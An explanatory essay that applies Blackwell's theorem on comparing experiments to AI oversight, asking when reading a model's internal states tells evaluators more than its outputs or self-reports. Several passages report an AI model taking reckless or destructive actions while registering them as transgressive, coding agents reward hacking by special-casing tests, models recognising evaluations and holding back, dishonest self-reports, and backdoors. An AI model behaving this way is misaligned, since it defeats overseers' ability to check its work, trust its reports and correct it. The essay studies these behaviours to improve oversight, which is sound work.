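# When an AI's internal states tell more than outside observation: the Blackwell criterion

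## What is being compared, and why does it matter for oversight?

Before a company releases an AI model, someone has to judge whether it is safe. That overseer, who may be a team inside the company or an outside evaluator, can study the model's outputs in tests, ask the model about itself, or read the internal states that the model computes between receiving a question and answering it. The Blackwell criterion, a result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s, gives the exact condition under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. It offers a precise way to ask whether an overseer learns more by looking inside a model than by watching it from outside.

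The AI company Anthropic drew on all three sources before releasing a large language model in June 2026 in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which sets out the company's tests, Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, but sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Readings of its internal states indicated that the model registered those actions as transgressive while carrying them out, which the actions alone had left open. In interviews, the model seemed settled and content, but it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be low and went ahead with the release.

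METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, assessed Mythos 5 with much less information. It could send the model text and receive replies through an API, and it had background knowledge about earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

### From input to output

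A language model is a program that continues text. It cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. In each of a series of layers, the model updates every token's list, partly by drawing in numbers from the lists of earlier tokens and partly by arithmetic on the list itself. After the last layer, it converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, thousands of times for a long answer.

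The weights are the fixed numbers that govern this arithmetic. Training sets them, by small adjustments to billions of weights at once, and afterwards they stay the same from one conversation to the next. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them.) Internal states, which researchers also call activations, are the numbers that the model computes from a particular input with the help of those weights, and they change with every token. Write *x* for the input, *θ* for the weights, *h* for the internal states and *y* for the next token of output. Then

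*h* = *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), and the model draws *y* from the probabilities *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *h*).

Anyone with the weights can recompute a model's internal states for any input, which is generally impossible with only a record of inputs and outputs. The internal states also contain much more data, since a big model may compute hundreds of thousands of internal numbers to produce one token.

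Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is text the model has produced, so it counts as output, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal states and even where a company hides it from users.

Internal states can't be interpreted by eye, and the simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property. Suppose a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code on its own, is told to make a faulty program pass its tests. The agent may repair the fault, or it may cheat by adding code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. To build a probe for cheating, an overseer collects runs of both kinds, labels them, and records the internal states *h* at some layer. The overseer then fits a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* is high for the cheating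 runs and low for the honest ones. If the score also separates runs not used in the fitting, the internal states carry information about cheating, at least in tasks of that sort. This kind of cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour.

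Probes have a requirement that will matter below: somebody has to know the right labels for the training examples.

### Who sees what

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for evaluators. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and examine outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each token. White-box access is full access, including activations and the ability to train the model further. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also lists "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, data and the company's own test results.

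Outside evaluators mostly have black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues say companies limit access because weights could be stolen, trade secrets could leak and safeguards would take up staff time, but they think companies can manage these problems with techniques from other industries. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models with a step change in capabilities, or where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Whether the benefits of white-box access justify the risks and staff time depends on how much more the evaluator learns.

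Outputs may also become weaker evidence over time. Evaluators often "red-team" a model, meaning they try to provoke it into misbehaving, and are somewhat reassured if it doesn't. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that this result is no longer very reassuring, because sufficiently capable models can recognise the test and hold back. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tracked such changes in its own testing of new models. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

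### Why "look inside" is not yet an argument

For some purposes, there is a good case for looking inside the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a special trigger sets off, so a tester who never happens on the trigger sees an ordinary model. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box evaluations are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, while white-box methods can often detect them. Internal states produce the outputs and vastly outnumber them, but whether they tell us more depends on what we want to know.

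Most of what a model computes has no bearing on whether it is safe. Its internal states hold a great deal of information about grammar, for instance, and an overseer can ignore nearly all of it. The overseer needs information about the state of interest, which is the fact they want to know, but they can easily measure a related fact instead. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes that auditors train probes to tell, from a model's activations, whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the activations contain information about the model's situation, however the model behaves, but this doesn't show that the model acts on that information.

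Anthropic went a step further with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal states examined transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored how far an internal recognition of being tested shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to tie that recognition to a concrete choice, against 32% to 36% for three other recent models. This may well be a clear win for reading internal states, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. An overseer deciding on release wants to know whether the model will act worse when it believes that nobody is testing it, and the 43% is a reason to worry about that but doesn't show whether it will.

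The value of information also depends on the decision. Suppose that withholding a model loses 1 unit of benefit, while releasing it loses nothing if it is safe and 50 units if it is dangerous. The overseer does better to release the model if the probability of danger is below 1 in 50, or 2%. If a probe reading raises that probability from 1% to 1.5%, the overseer has learned something but still releases the model. If the loss from a dangerous release were 80 units, the threshold would fall to 1.25%, and the overseer would withhold the model after the same reading. In later sections, a decision problem consists of the available actions, a payoff for each action in each state (here, safe or dangerous), and the probabilities the overseer starts with. For some decision problems, internal states add nothing. For example, if the overseer only needs to know whether a model can carry out a certain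 cyberattack, and the model does so in a test, the test result is enough.

The other side of the comparison is an outside observer, who sees inputs and outputs but neither weights nor internal states. This could be a member of the public reading one reply or a laboratory that sends a hundred thousand prompts. The member of the public may not even be reading the right model's answer, because when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request in a high-risk field such as cybersecurity, the public app has an older model answer instead. Outside observers may also have less time than a company's own team. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company's team has months and finds something in the internal states that outside evaluators missed in days, the reason may be its access to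 those states or its extra time.

METR's two evaluations show how hard it is to keep these things apart. In June, its tests failed to bound what Mythos 5 could do, and METR named harder tasks as the remedy, which require only black-box access. In the autumn, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2, again through an API, and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based that judgement mainly on the model's performance in one test and on what Anthropic had disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The evidence beyond the model's outputs therefore came from people at the company, and METR needed no activations to use it. A fair test of what internal states add has to give both observers the same inputs, time, skill and side information.

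### What a model may know that its overseers cannot learn

People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have a deeper worry than missing backdoors, which is that a model may hold information they can't check directly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this "inaccessible information". Suppose a model is trained to predict what a person, Alice, will say next. The trainers can check each prediction against what she says. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a claim about her thoughts in the same way.

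Christiano informally defines information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information would also supply it. All other information is inaccessible. The second condition would apply if, for example, a model trained to forecast tomorrow could also forecast next month. Christiano acknowledges that we cannot be sure such transfer works where nobody can check the result.

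Training a model to report what it has worked out about Alice may not make its reports honest. Suppose the trainers reward answers that are correct where they can check and plausible and consistent where they cannot. A model that honestly translates its representation of Alice into words would do well, but so would a model that works out which answer the trainers will rate highest. If the second model is capable enough, it scores at least as well as the first, and it may be easier to learn because it needs no machinery for translation. When asked whether Alice is happy, it gives a believable answer that is no evidence either way. An overseer faces the same problem when asking a model whether it would behave differently if nobody were watching.

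Reading the internal states might get around this, and much interpretability research is based on that hope. But the states could contain the information without the trainers being able to extract it. To train a probe for Alice's thoughts, they need correctly labeled examples, which they don't have.

Philosophers have also discussed the advantage a subject may have over outside observers, which they call privileged access. A person with a headache seems to know about it without consulting any evidence, while a doctor has to go by what the patient says and does. Descartes relied heavily on this idea, but Gilbert Ryle, in the twentieth century, thought people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. An AI model would have privileged access if it could learn something about itself that an equally equipped outsider could not learn as well. Fluent talk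 about itself is not good evidence of this ability. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their inner lives, and a model could produce a convincing self-description from that material alone, without introspection.

### Three comparisons

To compare these sources, we have to treat each one as a signal, which is anything an overseer observes whose probabilities depend on the state of interest. For the overseer of the coding agent, the state of interest might be whether the agent will cheat when it works on real software.

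One comparison is between an agent's internal states and its outputs. The overseer has the agent's test runs and needs to know whether the activations behind those runs would improve the forecast, and for which decisions the improvement is worth having.

Another comparison is between an agent's self-reports and its outputs. A self-report is also an output, so the question is what an observer learns by asking the agent as well as watching it. An observer who has followed the agent through a thousand tasks can already estimate how often it cheats. If the observer could have predicted the agent's answer from that record, the answer adds no information, even if it is accurate.

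The last comparison is between self-reports and internal states. A model computes its self-report from its internal states, which suggests that someone who could read those states perfectly wouldn't need to ask. But nobody reads them perfectly, and an overseer can ask in plain English about the exact fact at issue, which a probe may only approximate. UK AISI describes a similar trade-off in the research agenda of its Alignment Project: black-box methods can target specific propositions, while white-box methods might work even on a model that lies convincingly. Mythos 5 asked Anthropic to verify its self-reports against its internal states. That check works only if Anthropic can read the internal states well enough to catch a wrong self-report.

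## When is one signal better than another for every decision?

Companies and evaluators usually have to settle what an evaluator may see before anyone knows which decisions the evidence will inform. Blackwell's theorem gives the conditions under which they can choose between two signals without knowing those decisions. If there are finitely many states and possible observations, the mathematics involves only sums and a little geometry.

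### Signals and what they are worth

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to deploy a model. The state, *s*, is whether the model is unsafe or safe. A signal is a table with one row per state. Each row gives the probability of each observation the overseer might make in that state, so its entries add up to 1. Blackwell called such a table an "experiment".

In this invented example, the overseer could have either of two signals. The first, H, is an internal alarm that fires when a probe's score passes a cut-off. It fires with probability 0.9 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. The second, O, is a warning sign in the model's outputs. It appears half the time when H fires and never otherwise.

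| State | H fires | H silent | O appears | O absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Safe | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The payoff from action *a* in state *s* is *u*(*a*, *s*), and the prior *p*(*s*) is the probability the overseer initially assigns to *s*. Here the overseer can deploy or block the model. Deploying has a payoff of +1 if the model is safe and −3 if it is unsafe, while blocking has a payoff of 0 either way. The prior probability that the model is unsafe is 0.2.

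After an observation *x*, the overseer updates the prior by Bayes' rule,

*P*(*s* | *x*) = *p*(*s*) *P*(*x* | *s*) / Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *p*(*s′*) *P*(*x* | *s′*),

and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of the signal is the average payoff from doing this every time:

*V* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) *P*(*x* | *s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

With no signal, deploying earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20 on average, which is better than blocking. Deploying is the better action whenever the probability of "unsafe" is below 25%. The next table covers the four possible observations. Its first two columns of numbers show the probability that each observation occurs together with each state, and the payoff column weights the results of deploying by those probabilities.

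| Observation | With unsafe | With safe | Belief in "unsafe" | Payoff from deploying | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O appears | 0.09 | 0.04 | 69% | −0.23 | Block |
| O absent | 0.11 | 0.76 | 13% | +0.43 | Deploy |
| H fires | 0.18 | 0.08 | 69% | −0.46 | Block |
| H silent | 0.02 | 0.72 | 3% | +0.66 | Deploy |

So O is worth 0.43 and H is worth 0.66. An overseer who knew the state for certain would earn 0.80. A warning from either O or H raises the probability of "unsafe" to 69%. H is worth more because when it gives no warning, the probability of "unsafe" falls much further than when O gives none.

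### Garbling

H earned more in this one decision problem, with these payoffs and this prior. To say something about all decision problems, we need to compare the tables themselves. O is a garbling of H if there is a table *K* such that, for every observation *o* and every state *s*,

*P*(*o* | *s*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *K*(*o* | *h*) *P*(*h* | *s*).

*K*(*o* | *h*) is the probability of producing *o* after seeing the reading *h*. For each *h*, these probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to 1. They also must not depend on *s*, because whoever applies *K* sees only the reading of H. In the example, *K* produces a warning with probability 0.5 if H fires and 0 if H is silent. For an unsafe model, the probability of a warning is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.45, as it should be.

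The definition depends only on the two tables, not on how O is actually produced. Suppose the company builds a second alarm with the same error rates as H, and that in each state the two alarms' errors are independent. Each alarm is a garbling of the other, because their tables are identical. Yet an overseer who sees both earns 0.678, a little more than the 0.66 from one alone. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) distinguishes whether H is at least as good as O, which depends on each signal's own table, from whether H makes O redundant, which depends on how the two vary together. In the deployment example H does make O redundant, because once we know whether H fired, whether O appears is random and doesn't depend on the state.

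### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. O is a garbling of H.
2. H is worth at least as much as O in every decision problem.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credits H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman with the idea of comparing signals by the decisions they support. He proved there that the first condition implies the second, but he proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the general case for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction.

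Garbling is sufficient because an overseer with H can imitate an overseer with O. Suppose the overseer with O follows some rule for turning observations into actions. The overseer with H can take the reading *h*, draw a fake observation *o* with probability *K*(*o* | *h*), and follow the same rule. In every state, the fake observations have the same probabilities as the real ones, so the actions do too, and the expected payoff is the same. An overseer with H can therefore always do at least as well as one with O. In the example, the overseer with H imitates O by tossing a coin whenever H fires, blocking on heads, and deploying in all other cases. This gives an expected payoff of 0.43, the value of O. The overseer can do better by dropping the coin toss.

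The converse is harder to prove. If O is not a garbling of H, we have to find a decision problem in which O is worth more. Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*, finds one using the standard geometric fact that a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates a closed convex set from any point outside it.

Consider all the tables that someone could produce by garbling H into the possible observations of O. Each table is a list of numbers, one for each observation in each state, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The set of these points is convex, because tossing a coin to choose between two garblings is also a garbling. It is also closed and bounded. By assumption O's table lies outside the set, so some hyperplane separates them. Its coefficients are numbers *u*(*o*, *s*) such that

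Σ<sub>*o*,*s*</sub> *u*(*o*, *s*) *P*(*o* | *s*) > Σ<sub>*o*,*s*</sub> *u*(*o*, *s*) *G*(*o* | *s*)

for every garbling *G* of H.

Suppose there is one action for each possible observation of O, the coefficient *u*(*o*, *s*) is the payoff from action *o* in state *s*, and all states are equally likely. An overseer who sees O can take the action that matches the observation, which earns the left-hand side divided by the number of states. An overseer who sees H needs a rule, possibly a random one, for turning readings into actions. Applying any such rule to H produces a garbling of H, so the overseer earns at most the right-hand side divided by the number of states. O is therefore worth more in this decision problem, and the second condition fails.

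Börgers proves the same step with a zero-sum game, in which one player chooses the losses attached to each observation and the other chooses the garbling.

The choice of an equal prior in this construction does not affect the result. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, point out that an overseer with prior *q* and payoffs *u*(*a*, *s*) makes the same choices as one with prior *p* and payoffs *u*(*a*, *s*) *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*). So if H is at least as good as O for every set of payoffs under one prior that gives every state positive probability, it is at least as good under every prior. Two overseers who disagree about how likely a model is to be unsafe can therefore still agree on which signal to ask for.

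H has a strict advantage over O, because O is a garbling of H and H is worth more in the deployment problem. H isn't worth more in every problem. If the loss from deploying an unsafe model were only 0.4 instead of 3, the overseer would deploy even after an alarm, and both signals would be worth 0.72, the same as no signal.

### Beliefs further from the prior

The theorem can also be stated in terms of the overseer's beliefs after the observation, whose average always equals the prior. After observing H, the overseer's belief is 69% with probability 0.26 and 3% with probability 0.74, for an average of 20%. After observing O, it is 69% with probability 0.13 and 13% with probability 0.87, which also averages 20%.

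H produces more spread-out beliefs than O does. We can turn the distribution of beliefs that O produces into H's by keeping the 69% and splitting the 13%, so that it moves up to 69% about 15% of the time and down to 3% about 85% of the time. Statisticians call this a mean-preserving spread, because the average of the split is still 13%. Blackwell proved in 1951 that O is a garbling of H if and only if such a spread turns O's distribution into H's.

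A spread can't hurt the overseer, because each action's payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability of "unsafe". The overseer chooses the action with the highest payoff, so the best available payoff is a convex curve, and the average of a convex curve over two points is at least as high as the curve at the average of those points. In the deployment problem, the best payoff at belief *p* is the larger of 0 and 1 − 4*p*, which is 0.49 at 13% and averages 0.76 after the split. The general condition, which Börgers also proves, is that every convex function of beliefs has at least as high an average under H as under O.

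QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows that the beliefs from a garbled signal are weighted averages of the beliefs from the original, so they can't lie outside the original's range. H can bring the probability of "unsafe" down to 3%, but O never brings it below 13%, so H isn't a garbling of O.

Blackwell showed in 1953 that with only two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. H is at least as good as O for every decision if, at any rate of false alarms the overseer will accept, decisions based on H catch at least as many unsafe models. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, H catches 90% of unsafe models. The best rule based on O catches 48%, by blocking whenever the warning appears and also blocking a few of the other models at random. People who evaluate probes often plot detection against false alarms, and on that plot the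 condition is that H's best curve is nowhere below O's. With three or more states, checking every decision between two actions is not enough to show that one signal is at least as good for every decision.

### Checking for a garbling by computer

For larger tables, a computer can search for *K*. The unknowns are the numbers *K*(*o* | *h*), one for each pair of readings, and they must satisfy:

- *K*(*o* | *h*) ≥ 0 for every *o* and *h*;
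- Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *K*(*o* | *h*) = 1 for every *h*;
- Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *K*(*o* | *h*) *P*(*h* | *s*) = *P*(*o* | *s*) for every *o* and *s*.

All of these are linear in *K*, so the search is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that O is a garbling of H if and only if the program has a solution.

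We can do the reverse check by hand and try to rebuild H from O. Let *a* be the probability of sounding the alarm when O appears and *b* the probability of sounding it when O is absent. To match H, they would have to satisfy

0.45*a* + 0.55*b* = 0.9 (unsafe),
0.05*a* + 0.95*b* = 0.1 (safe).

The only solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. A probability can't be 2, so nobody can rebuild H from O.

When no solution exists, linear programming theory guarantees that some set of payoffs makes the supposed garbling worth more than the supposed original. These are the separating payoffs from the proof, and many solvers can return them. Rauh and colleagues note that the lack of a solution doesn't show how far a signal is from being a garbling, which requires a separate measure.

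The check also needs both tables in full. An overseer could estimate the table for an alarm with two readings from a modest number of models already known to be safe or unsafe. But raw internal states may consist of thousands of numbers per token, so nobody could fill in their table row by row.

### Pairs that the order does not rank

Many pairs of signals are unranked because neither is a garbling of the other, so which one is better depends on the decision. QuantEcon's example can be read as a comparison of two safety tests. The sensitive test flags every unsafe model and half of the safe ones, while the specific test flags half of the unsafe models and no safe ones. With the payoffs above, the specific test is worth 0.50 and the sensitive test 0.40. If deploying an unsafe model loses 6 instead of 3, the specific test is worth only 0.20, because half of the unsafe models still get through,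 while the sensitive test is still worth 0.40.

Blackwell's 1951 paper has an early example from statistics. A researcher knows how common two traits are in a population and wants to find out whether they are independent or associated to a certain degree. The researcher can draw people from those who have the first trait, those who lack it, those who have the second or those who lack that, and then check each person for the other trait. Blackwell showed that drawing from the rarest of the four groups is best for every decision and drawing from the most common group is worst. The two groups in between are generally unranked. (Signals without noise merely sort the states into groups, and one stands above another exactly when its groups subdivide the other's.)

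With more than two states, a small change in one probability can undo a ranking. Suppose a model can be safe, borderline or unsafe, and an alarm fires with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. A much weaker alarm with probabilities 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 is a garbling of it. If the weaker alarm's middle probability changes to 0.51, it is no longer a garbling. The strong alarm fires half the time both for a borderline model and for an even mixture of safe and unsafe models, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The changed alarm fires 51% of the time for the borderline model and 50% for the mixture, and this slight difference is useful for some decision. Blackwell gave examples of this kind and thought they suggested that the condition is quite strong when there are more than two states.

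Blackwell proved that if one signal is better than another for every decision, then *n* independent readings of the first are better for every decision than *n* independent readings of the second. He asked whether the converse holds, and it does not. For some pairs of signals, neither is better for every decision after a single reading, but one is after enough readings.

Another response, taken by *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025), is to weaken the order by dropping the requirement that the entries of *K* be probabilities. The weaker order ranks some pairs that Blackwell's leaves unranked, and any signal that identifies how common each state is ties for the top rank. O is then as good as H, because *K* may now contain a "probability" of 2. This order suits someone who wants to know what share of a large number of models is unsafe, because the frequency of O's warnings reveals that share. It is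 little use to an overseer deciding whether to deploy or block a single model.

### Why mutual information gives a different answer

Mutual information is a more familiar way to compare signals. It is the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the state, where uncertainty is measured as entropy in bits. Under a given prior, each signal has a single value, so we can rank any two signals. In the deployment example, H has 0.36 bits and O has 0.13.

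Ranking signals by mutual information agrees with Blackwell's order when one signal is a garbling of the other, because a garbling never has more mutual information than the original (the data processing inequality). But a signal can have more mutual information than another and still lead to worse decisions.

Suppose the company could instead commission an audit that establishes the truth 70% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. Under the prior of 0.2, the audit has 0.51 bits of mutual information with the state, compared with 0.36 for H, and it has more than H under every prior that leaves the state uncertain. Yet in the deployment problem the audit is worth 0.62 and H is worth 0.66. After an inconclusive audit, the overseer still has only the prior and deploys, so an unsafe model gets through with probability 0.06, compared with 0.02 under H. If the loss from deploying an unsafe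 model were 10, the overseer would block after an inconclusive audit, and the audit would be worth 0.56 and H 0.52. The two signals are therefore unranked. Information theorists have known since the 1970s that a signal can have more mutual information under every prior without being better for every decision. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) cites such cases to explain why Blackwell's theorem is stronger than the data processing inequality.

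Two signals with equal mutual information can also differ in value, depending on the decision. If safe and unsafe are equally likely, the sensitive and specific tests have exactly the same mutual information, about 0.31 bits. In QuantEcon's comparison, someone who switches decisions at a 20% probability of "unsafe" gains from the sensitive test and nothing from the specific one. Someone who switches at 60% gains twice as much from the specific test as from the sensitive one.

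One problem is that entropy counts any reduction in uncertainty, even about differences that don't affect the decision. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, in one of which the agent earns nothing whatever it does. The signal with more mutual information is good at detecting that state, and an agent using it earns 3/8. The other signal is better at detecting one of the states that matter, and an agent using it earns 1/2.

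Even if one signal has at least as much mutual information as another with every further fact linked to the state, the second signal may not be a garbling of the first. The result changes if we instead compare the chance of guessing each fact correctly. Buscemi (2016), in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, shows that if the first signal gives at least as good a chance for every such fact, the second must be a garbling of the first.

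## When do internal states tell more than an outside observer can see?

In the deployment example, the output warning O was a garbling of the internal alarm H because the numbers made it one. In a language model, the way the model produces text has the same effect, because it draws the output *y* at random from probabilities that it computes from its internal states *h*. If the random draw has nothing to do with the state of interest *s*, the output depends on *s* only through the internal states:

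*P*(*y* | *h*, *s*) = *P*(*y* | *h*).

Averaging over the internal states gives

*P*(*y* | *s*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*y* | *h*) *P*(*h* | *s*),

which is the definition of a garbling, with the model's own sampling rule as the table *K*. By Blackwell's theorem, an overseer who sees the internal states can do at least as well as one who sees the output, whatever the decision. This is a derivation and needs no experiment. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, take the same step for groups of language models. They show that a vote or debate among the models is a garbling of the models' pooled private information, and they note that this follows directly from the definition.

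The result holds for the full set of internal states, up to and including the final token probabilities. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model's last layer. The internal states in the middle of the network are the same either way, and only the output differs. A probe's score carries even less information than those states, so an output may well reveal cheating that the probe misses. Even the full set doesn't include the random draw that picks each token. To find out whether a company's server really samples at random or always takes the likeliest token, the overseer has to look at the tokens, because the probabilities are the same in both cases.

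In practice, an insider who can read a model's internal states can also read its output. The output alone adds nothing to the full internal states, but it can add information when combined with other sources. For example, if a file records whether the model is safe and its password is the model's output, someone who had only the internal states could not open it. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show when one signal stays at least as good as another whatever else the observer has access to. Each observation of the better signal must reveal either the state of the world or what the other observer saw. An insider who sees both the internal states and the output always meets this condition.

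### When the advantage is strict

An insider never does worse than an outside observer, because the insider can always ignore the internal states. The internal states give a strict advantage over the output exactly when the state of interest, *s*, still depends on them once we know the output. This means that some output could have come from two different sets of internal states that lead to different beliefs about *s*.

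To prove this, start with the outsider's belief after seeing *y*. It is the average of the beliefs that an insider might hold after the same output:

*P*(*s* | *y*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *y*) *P*(*s* | *h*, *y*).

For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the average squared distance from the average. Apply this to the insider's beliefs for each state, add up over the states, and average over the outputs (written E):

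E Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *h*, *y*)² = E Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *y*)² + E Σ<sub>*s*</sub> [*P*(*s* | *h*, *y*) − *P*(*s* | *y*)]².

If the insider's beliefs have the same distribution as the outsider's, the left-hand side equals the first term on the right, so the last term is zero. An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so the two observers hold the same belief in every case that can occur and therefore do equally well in every decision problem.

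If their beliefs sometimes differ, the insider does better in the following decision problem. Each observer announces a probability *a*(*s*) for every state and receives 2*a*(*s*) − Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *a*(*s′*)² when the true state is *s*. Observers do best by announcing their actual beliefs, which earns them the sum of the squares of those probabilities on average. The insider's average payoff therefore exceeds the outsider's by the last term of the equation, which is positive.

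In the deployment example, H earns 0.850 in this forecasting problem and O earns 0.752. All of the difference comes from the 87% of cases in which no warning appears in the outputs. The alarm has fired in about 15% of those cases, and only the insider can tell which. When the warning does appear, the alarm must have fired, so the two observers hold the same belief.

Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the identity about squares also underlies another of Blackwell's results, the Rao–Blackwell theorem on reducing the variance of an estimate. Paxton also describes an open problem, which is to test whether one language model's representations rank above another's in Blackwell's order. Within a single model, the internal states are already known to rank at least as high as the output, so the only thing left to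 test is whether they rank strictly higher.

The proof does not use the assumption about the random draw, because the insider also sees the output. It therefore applies to any partial reading of the internal states that is combined with the output. For example, a probe's score gives an overseer a strict advantage exactly when the state of interest still depends statistically on the score, given the reply.

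De Heide (2026) gives a general version of the criterion in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*. A summary of some data is as good as the data for every later decision exactly when it is sufficient, meaning that once we know the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities in every state. The theorem covers summaries that involve no randomness, so to apply it to a model we have to count the random draw as part of the data. *On Experiments* (2025) also defines sufficiency for noisy summaries.

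De Heide's proof also shows that an output can merge two sets of internal states without loss only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same whether the model is safe or unsafe. For example, if one set is twice as likely as the other when the model is unsafe, it must also be twice as likely when the model is safe. If no two sets have such a constant ratio, every summary that merges any of them loses something for some decision. One token of output merges an enormous number of internal states, but most of the differences between them concern things like grammar, and states that differ only in those ways may have a constant ratio for a question about safety. We can't determine from the criterion alone whether internal states have a strict advantage over the output, because that depends on the model and the question.

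### What the outsider holds

Most outsiders have more than a single reply. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes what evidence different investigators have after an incident. A model's owner has its weights and training data. A business that uses someone else's model has logs, system prompts (the standing instructions it gives the model) and records of the model's actions. A regulator who arrives afterwards usually has only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour. The paper calls the business's position "grey-box" access, although it includes no internal states. Charnock and colleagues use the same term for access that can include activations. The label alone therefore doesn't show which comparison applies, so it is better to list what the outsider has.

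| The outsider holds | Compared with the internal states of one run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The output of that run | Internal states are at least as good, and strictly better if the criterion holds | Derivation from Blackwell |
| The input too, for a question about the input only | Internal states are never better, and usually tie | Derivation, plus a published theorem about transformers for the tie |
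| The input too, for a question about the model | Internal states together with the input are at least as good | Derivation |
| Outputs from many other inputs | Either side may be better, or neither | Derivation |
| The weights, the input and the random seed | Internal states add nothing | Derivation |

### An outsider who also has the input

Some questions are only about the input, such as whether a prompt comes from a test or whether a document contains a hidden instruction. The model computes its internal states from the input and its weights. If the weights have no bearing on the question, the internal states are a garbling of the input and can't be more useful than the input for any decision. For example, an auditor who has the prompt can't use a probe to learn more about whether it comes from a test.

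Internal states could be less informative than the input if the model threw part of it away. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens in standard language models that read text from left to right, even though many of a transformer's operations merge different values. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different results. The theorem holds even for the list of numbers at the last token alone.

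The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token lists as a function of the weights. The model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One setting of the weights that gives the prompts different lists rules out the first case, and such a setting can be built by making the last token copy information from the first place where the prompts differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the settings that give any two of them the same list still have no volume, and random starting weights fall among them with probability zero. Training can't move the weights there either, because a step of gradient descent doesn't turn a region that has volume into one that has none.

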